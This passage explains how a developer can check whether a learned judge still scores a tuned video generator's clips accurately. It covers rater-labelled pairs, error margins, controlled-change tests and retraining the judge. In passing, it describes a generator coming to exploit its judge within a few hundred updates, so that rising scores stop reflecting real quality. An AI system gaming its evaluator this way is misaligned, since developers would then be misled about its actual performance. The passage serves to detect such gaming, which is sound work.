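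The judge also needs testing on the tuned generator's clips. Raters can label pairs of these clips made for the same prompt, and the developer can compare the judge's accuracy on them with its accuracy before the generator was tuned. With 200 pairs, the standard error is a little over three percentage points, small enough to detect a fall from 75% to 60%. If accuracy has dropped close to the 50% expected from guessing, a further rise in the judge's score is almost no evidence that the videos have improved.

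A developer can run a cheaper partial test by applying the controlled changes to the tuned generator's own clips, which requires no new labels. This test covers only flaws that somebody has thought of in advance, whereas raters can notice new ones.

Developers can also use the new human labels to retrain the judge. Su and colleagues object that collecting labels is too slow, because a generator can start producing clips that its judge scores wrongly within a few hundred updates. A developer can pause training while people label the new clips, though this takes time and money. New labels would also correct an assumption in CORE and SHIFT, which always train the judge to rank the dataset's video above the generated one. As the generator improves, some of its clips will be better than the dataset's videos, and only new comparisons can train the judge to rank those clips higher.
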